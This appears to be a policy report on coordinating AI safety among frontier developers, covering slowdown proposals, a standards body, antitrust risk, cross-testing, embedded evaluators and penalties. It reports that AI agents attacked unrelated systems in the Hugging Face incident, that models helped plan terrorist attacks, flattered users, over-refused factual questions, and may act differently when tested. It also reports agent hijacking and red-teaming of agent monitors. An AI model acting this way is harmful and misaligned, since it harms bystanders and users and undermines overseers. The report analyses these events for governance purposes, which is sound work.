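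The speed of progress makes this problem worse. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software task an AI system can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, or eightfold in a year. A safety team that needs a year to understand a fault will finish after much more capable models are on sale. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them well. He wrote that developers could have that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" if they coordinated, because everyone would wait.

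A developer that tests thoroughly for dangerous behaviour is more likely to find some, and then has to delay its model while less thorough rivals release theirs. A common test would remove the advantage that developers gain by testing less thoroughly.

The argument is stronger for long delays than for short ones or for testing. Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks without waiting for anyone else, and several developers already pay for serious tests. But six weeks is much shorter than the extra year Amodei has in mind, and a company that stopped for a year by itself would probably fall behind several rivals.

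### Why Zuckerberg and Huang think companies can manage alone

*Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Zuckerberg's social media post responding to Amodei's essay. Zuckerberg argued that developers already have a strong reason to align their models, because people won't use agents that don't do what they ask. Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to wait. Huang said a company with an unsafe product should pause and fix it, but companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". He saw no need for new laws or an industry-wide slowdown.

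Both men argued against slowing down in those remarks, and neither discussed shared tests. Two weeks later, both signed the White House accord, which includes outside audits. But Huang's objection to new laws would apply to the compulsory stage of the Hassabis plan.

Their argument works well when the customer suffers the harm. If an agent deletes its owner's files or wastes its owner's money, people will stop paying for it, and a company can foresee this. The argument works much less well when somebody else suffers, as in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, where agents attacked systems that had nothing to do with their task. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will prefer a model that provides it, and that model meets the only requirement in Zuckerberg's argument, which is to do what its user asks.

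Courts can make a company pay for harm it causes to strangers. Neither executive relied on this in the remarks that Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, but Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, did when she argued that existing laws already cover dangerous or defective products, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) reports that the FTC has since begun to investigate these companies over possible risks to consumers.

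Liability is limited, though, because a court can't take more than a company has. If a company worth $100 billion caused $500 billion of damage, its owners would bear at most a fifth of the loss, so they would spend too little to prevent it. Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Customers and courts could deal with most faulty products and still fail to prevent accidents of that size, which are the ones a standards body would exist to stop.

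Developers that use separate tests are less likely to all make the same mistake. Suppose five developers each use their own test, and each test independently misses a certain danger 20% of the time. All five will miss it only 0.03% of the time. If they instead share a better test that misses it 10% of the time, all five will miss it 10% of the time, but the chance that at least one misses it falls from 67% to 10%. The common test is therefore better if a single dangerous release is enough to cause a catastrophe, and may be worse if the world can cope with one dangerous model but not with five.

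### Who would write the rules?

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, objected more to who was asking for the tests than to the tests themselves. He said in September that companies seeking regulation and an exemption from competition law at the same time set off "all of my alarm bells", though he added that this was his personal opinion (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that a few companies with the same commercial interests should not write the rules for such an important technology.

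This is the charge of regulatory capture. One way it could happen is through the definition of a frontier developer, which determines who has to pay for tests and who can vote on them. Thomas therefore wants the government to set the definition. If the body's founders set it, they could make it broad enough to burden small companies or narrow enough to keep the votes to themselves. They could also choose tests that suit their own models. Thomas notes that every rule burdens some developers more than others, and considers this an advantage because members will want their rivals inspected. But it would also let a majority choose rules that mainly burden a minority.

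Seats on the board matter for the same reason. Suppose a board has seven independent members and five from the industry, three of whom come from the founding companies. The founders need four more votes to pass a rule. If the board had only the five industry members, the three founders could pass any rule on their own. Thomas would let member developers elect the industry governors but would require candidates for independent seats to win majorities among both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones.

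The Hassabis plan included some protection against capture. It gave the board an independent majority, reserved seats for open-source developers, and exempted models below the frontier. However, a start-up would lose the exemption when its models reached the frontier, which is when the leading developers would most want the start-up delayed.

Some critics fear the opposite kind of capture, in which the rules are too weak to constrain any developer. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI. A standards body could have both faults if its test were easy to pass but expensive to take. Large companies would pass easily and small ones would struggle with the paperwork, but the public would be no safer.

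Ferguson's earlier remarks suggest a possible motive for the leaders. In August he called competition between developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Leaders facing that competition would benefit from a barrier to entry, but this is not evidence that they designed the plan to create one.

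### Explaining who stood where

| Person | Slowing down together | A common regulator or standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed it | Wanted a federal agency; his company is helping to plan the private body |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Supports it | Proposed the FINRA model |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Supports it | Praised the Hassabis plan; his company is helping to plan the private body |
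| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Endorsed Amodei's essay | Praised the Hassabis plan in July; reportedly lobbied against the body |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Thinks it unnecessary | His company is not among the founders |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Opposes it | Sees no need for new laws |
| Aidan Gomez, Cohere | Criticised Amodei's proposal | Objects to rules written by a few companies |

The three companies planning the body had the three highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's index in October. That is nearly the opposite of what should have happened if developers mainly feared that a common rule would help their rivals catch up, since the leaders would then have resisted and the followers would have been keen. A leader might still support a rule that raised its rivals' costs or fixed everyone in their current order, and that would explain why Cohere's co-founder objects. But it doesn't explain why Musk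 and Nadella, whose companies were behind, praised the Hassabis plan, or why Google would want to fix an order in which it was third. Anthropic also asked for an agency that could block its next model, which a company that wanted only to protect its lead would have little reason to do.

Huang's position is the easiest to explain by business model. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, who would presumably buy fewer if they trained models more slowly. Yet Google also designs AI chips and rents out computing power, and it backs the body. Companies that publish their weights, as Meta has for many of its models, also have reason to worry, because they can't fix a released model that later fails a test, and the Hassabis plan covers open models. But Zuckerberg says that Meta uses a significant majority of its computing power to serve people rather than to develop self-improving AI. If so, a limit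 on self-improvement would restrict Meta less than its rivals, and one might have expected him to favour one.

Beliefs about the danger of AI separate Amodei and Hassabis from Zuckerberg and Huang fairly well. Hassabis told Axios that today's cyber risks are "warning shots" and that much worse capabilities could be in open models within 18 months. Someone who believes that will give up a good deal of profit to prevent it. But people who share the fear disagree about the remedy. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in a lawsuit against the slowdown, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between AI companies control its safety. People's beliefs may also follow their interests, since a chip seller can conclude that speed is harmless more comfortably than a safety-minded developer can.

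Politics explains when developers proposed a standards body better than it explains which of them supported one. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis published their plans within five weeks of one another, during a period when Washington twice restricted or delayed new models. An agreed procedure must have looked better than another unexpected restriction or delay. The companies also gave up on federal oversight only when the White House draft stalled, so the private body seems to have been their second choice. Fear of offending the president does not explain the opposition well, however, because his administration was divided and Bessent had helped to develop a plan much like Hassabis's.

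Musk's position is the hardest to explain. According to the lawsuit, he wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour of Amodei's essay, yet he reportedly lobbied against the standards body. If that report is accurate, he may have objected to who would be in charge. Endorsing the essay did not restrict him, whereas the body would give three of his competitors a say over when he could release a model. Gomez's objection is similar. Fearon's work on bargaining between states suggests why control of the body could matter more than any single test, since whoever controls it now can shape the rules that everyone has to accept later.

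Differences in belief therefore seem to explain much of the dispute over pace, while much of the dispute over the standards body seems to be about who would control the rules. The evidence for this is thin because each executive's beliefs and interests mostly favor the same position. There would be better evidence if the companies' relative positions changed, for example if Anthropic fell well behind and still supported a limit on pace, or if Meta took the lead and began to support one.

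### Which agreements are probably legal?

Agreements between rivals carry legal risk in the United States, whatever their purpose. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of them by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause in AI development as such an agreement.

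The table combines the analyses by Felstead and Mondaq. No court has yet ruled on most of these arrangements for AI.

| What developers do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One slows down by its own decision | Low | There is no agreement |
| They share attack patterns, vulnerabilities and defences | Low | Agencies approved similar sharing for cybersecurity in 2014 |
| They run safety tests together, and each decides what to do about the results | Fairly low | The agreement leaves release decisions to each company |
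| Each hires the same auditor, whose findings can trigger a pause at all of them | Uncertain | One company's failed test restricts its rivals' products |
| They agree on release dates or a maximum pace | High | A court may treat it as a limit on output |
| They obey a law that requires them to stop | Low | Following a legal order is not a conspiracy |

Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself could be too dangerous. Developers would therefore do better to argue that an agreement helps competition. That argument is plausible for shared tests, which let customers compare products, but much harder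 to make for a shared limit on how fast developers advance their AI.

Felstead points out that each of the steps a pause depends on is also evidence of an illegal agreement. A pause holds only if the developers commit to it, notify one another of problems, check that everyone has stopped and punish anyone who hasn't. In models of repeated competition, detection and punishment make cooperation possible, but a company's lawyers would advise it to avoid both unless the government had approved them.

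In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). But OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the three companies needed no waiver to talk about safety. By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

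The agencies were unenthusiastic. Ferguson called regulation combined with an exemption "moat-digging." The Justice Department was friendlier. Stanley Woodward, who heads its Antitrust Division, thought developers could cooperate on safety under existing law and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Mondaq reports that the department was considering new guidance. The department can also issue a business review letter, in which it tells a company whether it intends to challenge a specific plan.

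Most of the competition lawyers and other experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, and many wanted guidance instead. One said industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that suppress competition. Another worried that technology would soon make an exemption written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can withdraw guidance more easily.

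Guidance wouldn't fully protect the companies, because it binds only the agencies that issue it. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, though a court may find the guidance persuasive. Felstead (2025) had already warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of scrutiny could deter developers from joint tests that would benefit everyone. Only a statute would remove most of the problem. Thomas suggests a quicker route: the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from competition law. Both routes would bring back the government involvement that the September plan left out.

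### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to improve their models more slowly. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and ask for an injunction and triple damages.

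The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports instead of leaked emails. They claim that Amodei's essay was an offer, which Musk, Altman and Hassabis accepted the same day. Amodei had written that some discussions would need a waiver, and Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they also use as evidence a July statement in which senior staff at several developers acknowledged intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is the best explanation of why the companies want a common rule.

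The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, but they complain that subscribers pay the same price for a product that improves less than it would have under competition. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, calls this a "quality-adjusted overcharge". In a hypothetical case where slower progress made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less, each subscriber would lose $12 a year, or $36 after damages are tripled. With 10 million subscribers, the damages would be $360 million for each year of the agreement. Damages of that size suggest why a company's lawyers would take even a doubtful case seriously.

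This case looks doubtful on the public evidence. Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan, admitting embedded evaluators, and that step limits nobody's pace. Amodei's second step includes limits on pace, but he wrote that some of the coordination would need government support. Agreeing in public that an industry should slow down is different from agreeing to do it. The plaintiffs might find more evidence in the private meetings. They allege that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since July.

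They would also have to show harm, and they concede that no effect on products has appeared yet. Progress still looked fast in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 took a clear lead on Epoch AI's index. That doesn't rule out a slowdown, because Anthropic must have done much of the work on the model before September.

SpaceXAI asked the court to separate the claims against it and send them to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants. The ruling did not decide whether the companies made an agreement or whether any agreement was illegal. The court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December, close to the earliest date three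 of the defendants hoped to launch their standards body.

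## Can rivals check each other without giving away secrets?

A developer that intends to obey a common rule may refuse to sign it because it can't see whether its rivals obey. Suppose developer A gains 1 from the rule if developer B complies and loses 1 if B cheats. If A thinks B has a 40% chance of complying, signing is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so A refuses. Inspections would remove the doubt, but B will want to inspect A as well. If B's inspectors learn secrets worth 1.5 to A, A ends up with −0.5 even though both companies keep the rule. If an inspector gave away secrets worth only 0.4, A would be left with 0.6 and would sign.

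Equal access would hurt the leader more than the follower. But B only needs to know whether A ran the agreed tests and acted on the results, not how A trains its models.

### What companies report about themselves

The easiest check is for each company to test its own models and publish the results. The company chooses what to reveal, so it can protect its secrets but also leave out whatever looks worst. Anthropic had a Claude model review part of its August 2026 risk report and published the model's criticisms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to the review, one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that the model rated among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Publishing them was unusually open,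 but a rival still couldn't learn what happened in the incident.

An outside reviewer can see more. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff, but METR still had to take many of the answers on trust. A later Anthropic report relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how employees used its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

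### What government testers see

A government can test every company's models without competing with any of them. CAISI, the US testing center, says developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then see what a model could do for someone who had got around its safeguards. CAISI also says its agreements allow testing in classified settings.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI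 and UK AISI* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Britain's AISI used OpenAI's internal policies and unreleased versions of its models to test the company's protections against biological misuse, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

This work makes products safer, but rivals learn little from it because the results go mainly to the developer and to officials. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials did not disclose even the measures or start date of the unpublished framework. A company that knew nothing about the tests could hardly be reassured that its rival had passed them.

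Developers can also withdraw from CAISI's voluntary agreements. Tom's Hardware reported in May that the center had no permanent legal standing. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) describes a Senate bill, still in preparation in September, that would let the commerce secretary test new models before release.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

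In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on the same day in August. Each company used the other's API, which lets outside software use a model, and relaxed some of its own filters so that the tests could run. They were looking for harmful tendencies in the models themselves, not faults in finished products such as ChatGPT.

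*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A Claude-based agent invented situations and played the user in long conversations with four OpenAI models and two Claude models. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was grading. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks, more readily than the testers expected. Every model except o3 was prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

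OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get around their safety training. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

Each company published results favorable to the other, which is some evidence that competitors can test each other honestly. But the models were already on sale, and neither company had to delay anything if its model did badly. A rival whose warning could delay a release would have a commercial reason to report problems on weak evidence.

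API access can also help a competitor build better products. Before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, according to Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI’s access to Claude models*. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the companies' models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, but the company said OpenAI could keep access for benchmarking and safety tests. This distinction is hard to enforce, because testing whether Claude refuses a request also shows OpenAI how Claude refuses it.

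*OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a more formal arrangement, reported in September 2026. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would test the other's commercial models through the API and keep none of the data. This ban would presumably help prevent distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers.

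OpenAI and Anthropic may already have dropped their plan to test each other's AI. Rai wrote on 22 September that they were negotiating. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relayed a report that they had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The original story, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, places the talks before the year's security incidents, which fits Ehsan's account better. Neither Rai nor Ehsan describes a signed agreement.

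Ehsan suggests that legal liability makes rivals' agreements to check each other's models unstable. If a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing, anyone the model harms can use the warning in court. A company that never lets rivals check its models avoids that risk, so the first to agree is at a disadvantage unless a rule binds every company.

Even a signed agreement would have missed some of the most dangerous models, because it covered only models on sale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

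### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators see how a company trains its models, so they can also learn its most valuable secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies disputed parts of that description. They were worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and banning anyone embedded at one company from working at another during the same period. The ban would protect secrets, but it would also prevent the people best placed to compare two companies from doing so.

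Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six employees of the outside evaluator METR have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms come close to what a rival needs, because they let Anthropic keep its training methods secret while making it hard to hide that it had skipped an agreed test.

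Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. They can use some of the same source code, training data and partly trained models as its researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the main terms:

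- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models secretly work against their developer and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

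Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. But a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

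As Zvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had listed that check among the evaluators' jobs. For a common rule, this is the biggest gap, because Anthropic could learn a good deal about OpenAI's models from the published reports but not whether OpenAI would keep an agreement.

| Method | What the checker can examine | What rivals still can't learn |
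|---|---|---|
| Company's own report | Whatever the company chooses to measure | Anything it leaves out |
| Government testing | Models before release, often without safeguards | Most of the results |
| Proposed cross-testing pact | Models already on sale | How a company trains and uses unreleased models |
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems | Model architecture and any evidence Anthropic redacts |
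| OpenAI's four evaluators | Agreed models, data and staff | Whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments |

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. They would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right about a full audit, but six people might manage the much smaller job of checking whether a company ran five agreed tests before a release.

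### Why the same test gives different scores

Two companies can run the same test honestly and still get results that nobody can compare, and a poor setup can make a model look safer than it is. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic ran OpenAI's models mostly in software it had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 clearly misused tools in about 6% of the conversations, often by announcing that they would use a tool and then not using it. In a separate test of whether models could sabotage a task unnoticed, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's and so looked more dangerous. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to Anthropic's software, which didn't preserve the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next.

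Results can also depend on the prompts, settings and grader. For one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that people had designed to defeat OpenAI's own models. Claude did well, but it might have done worse against people looking for its weaknesses. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4 did worse on OpenAI's tests for scheming. In another test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

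CAISI found a working attack on ChatGPT Agent only when it looked a second time. More computing power can change a result in the same way, because it allows more attempts. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. Two companies could therefore truthfully report 5% and 99% for the same model, if one reported the success rate per attempt and the other the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts.

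A common protocol would have to specify at least:

- which version of the model to test, and whether its safeguards are on
- which tools the model can use and how long it can reason
- how many attempts it gets, and how much computing power
- how much time and expertise the human testers have
- how to score refusals, and how to check the grader for errors
- which result counts as a failure.

Identical settings wouldn't always be fair, as Anthropic's difficulties with OpenAI's models show. A better test would give each model the same budget and let people who know it well choose the prompts and tools. But the people who know a model best usually work for its developer, which has a reason not to try hard to bring out dangerous abilities, so an outsider would need to check their effort. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

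Having one organisation do the testing helps, but it isn't enough to make companies' results comparable. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies. But the OpenAI test had twice as many people, and the Anthropic test covered only part of the company's systems, so counting the weaknesses wouldn't show which company was safer.

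In September, OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on international standards, including shared benchmarks for safeguards and a common system for reporting incidents, according to Rai. OpenAI did not want these standards to automatically become a requirement for approval before release. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could write the protocol, though its members would then be setting the rules for their own evaluations.

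### How large would a penalty have to be?

Suppose a test would delay a new model's release by 30 days, and the model would bring in $6.7 million of extra profit a day. Skipping the test would then be worth about $200 million to the developer. If regulators detect one such breach in five, the expected penalty is a fifth of the actual one, so the actual penalty has to exceed $200 million ÷ 0.2 = $1 billion to deter the developer.

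The EU AI Act's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, comes closest.

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed | Turnover at which a 3% fine is that large |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4 billion | $133 billion |
| 20% | $1 billion | $33 billion |
| 50% | $400 million | $13 billion |
| 80% | $250 million | $8 billion |

The maximum fine could deter a company as large as Google even if regulators missed most breaches. It would be too small to deter a developer with $10 billion in turnover unless regulators detected about two in three breaches.

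American penalties are much smaller. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, caps fines at $1 million per violation, so it would take 1,000 violations to reach $1 billion. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on a different law, against unfair business practices, and seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget. At that rate, it would take 400,000 violations to reach $1 billion. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". At one violation per incident, OpenAI would owe $200,000. The total could be far larger if a court counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a separate violation.

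Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This would tie the penalty to the gain, but it wouldn't be enough by itself, because a developer that had to return its $200 million one time in five would still keep $160 million on average.

Very large penalties can also put off honest developers. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant developer 1% of the time, a $1 billion penalty adds $10 million to its expected cost of signing. Raising the detection rate from 20% to 80% would allow a penalty a quarter as large to deter violations equally well. With the same rate of false accusations, that would cut the expected cost to $2.5 million. Embedded evaluators could therefore make a rule both easier to enforce and more acceptable, as long as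 the developer didn't lose more from leaked secrets than it saved.

### Do evaluators depend on the companies they examine?

An evaluator may go easy on a company that pays it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is funding its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed. Developers could instead use evaluators with other sources of money. METR, a nonprofit, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it should be less worried about losing a client.

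Even well-funded evaluators depend on developers for access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. They stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing after OpenAI's redactions and their own edits. But they admitted they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. An evaluator with plenty of money and no wish to please OpenAI would have the same worry.

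Many people qualified to be evaluators have worked for the companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, even though he had given up his shares in the company. Excluding everyone who has worked for the companies would make evaluators more independent but less able to understand what they were evaluating.

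Evaluators also rely on a company's current staff to tell them where to look. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, reportedly for improperly sharing information with outside safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give other employees a reason to tell evaluators less.

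The best reply to these objections is that evaluators have criticised their hosts and kept their access. In May, METR (2026) publicly reported that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. That is only one case, and Anthropic had more to lose than most companies by excluding a critic, because it competes partly on its reputation for safety. OpenAI also kept working with METR after the Hugging Face report, but on a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

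A legal right of access would let evaluators publish harsh findings without risking future access. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators in his outline for legislation, and OpenAI reportedly supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would make developers submit new models to independent evaluators. But companies could pick lenient evaluators if they could still choose their own.

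## Can common rules hold while some developers or countries stay outside?

Even a well-enforced rule constrains only the developers it covers. If developers A and B each wait 30 days for a review, neither gains on the other, but both lose 30 days to developer C, which ignores the rule. C is an outsider, a developer or country that a common rule doesn't bind.

### How much an outsider takes from the members

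Suppose each of A's new models earns $5 million a day in extra profit. Once C offers an equally good model, A keeps that profit only from customers who would never buy from C. A normally replaces a model after 180 days, and the rule delays every model, including the replacement, by 30 days.

The review only delays A's profit from customers who would never buy from C, since they start and stop paying 30 days later. A permanently loses 30 days of profit from all other customers, because the review delays A's model but not the day C matches it.

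| Time C needs to match A's model | Share of A's extra profit from customers who would buy from C | A's loss on each model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80% | $120 million |
| 3 months | 10% | $15 million |
| 7 months | 80% | None |

The $120 million is more than a fifth of what the model would have earned. If C needs seven months, A's replacement arrives before C catches up, so A loses only time. An outsider that is close behind the members and sells to the same customers can therefore determine whether they accept a rule, but they can nearly ignore one that is far behind or sells to different people.

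Chinese developers meet both conditions in only part of the market. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind in December 2026. That gap could worry a company that sells mostly to programmers, who switch models easily, but it would hardly bother one that sells to the US Navy, which has already blocked DeepSeek.

The loss also shrinks if C catches up by distillation, which means training on the answers of A's models. C can't do this until A releases a model, so a 30-day review would delay C too.

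An outsider also reduces the safety that members get in return for the cost of complying. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a rule halves that chance for those who obey it. If all five obey, the total risk falls from 9.6% to 4.9%. If one stays out, it still falls to 5.9%, which is most of the benefit. But if the outsider is careless and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the rule cuts the total only from 17% to 13.5%, because it doesn't affect the most dangerous developer.

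### Closing the market to untested models

The main remedy is a market access condition, a rule that only products meeting a standard may be sold in a country. Suppose C makes $400 million a year in profit, and testing would cost it $100 million. If 60% of its profit comes from the members' markets, it would lose $240 million by staying outside, so it submits to the tests. If only 15% does, it would lose $60 million, so it stays outside. The threat of exclusion from New York and London worked on Japan's banks because they badly needed access to those cities.

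An AI model is harder to shut out of a market than a bank. Once C has published a model's weights, an American company can download them and run the model on its own servers without buying anything from C, so the condition would have to bind the companies that host the model or build products on it. C can also keep competing in countries that have no such condition. Closing a market doesn't remove the danger either, since a criminal can use an untested model from anywhere.

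The threat of exclusion grows with every country that adopts the same condition, so it matters whether American allies would accept an American test. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to let an industry-funded US body set international standards. They propose reserving seats on it for allied governments from the start. The founders would give up some control, but outsiders would have far more reason to take the test if the certificate gave them access to the American, European and Japanese markets rather than the American market alone.

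### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed plan for such a condition is from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. It would work roughly like this:

1. Countries with leading AI industries set up regulators and help other countries to build similar ones.
2. A group of willing states founds an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards together with the national regulators.
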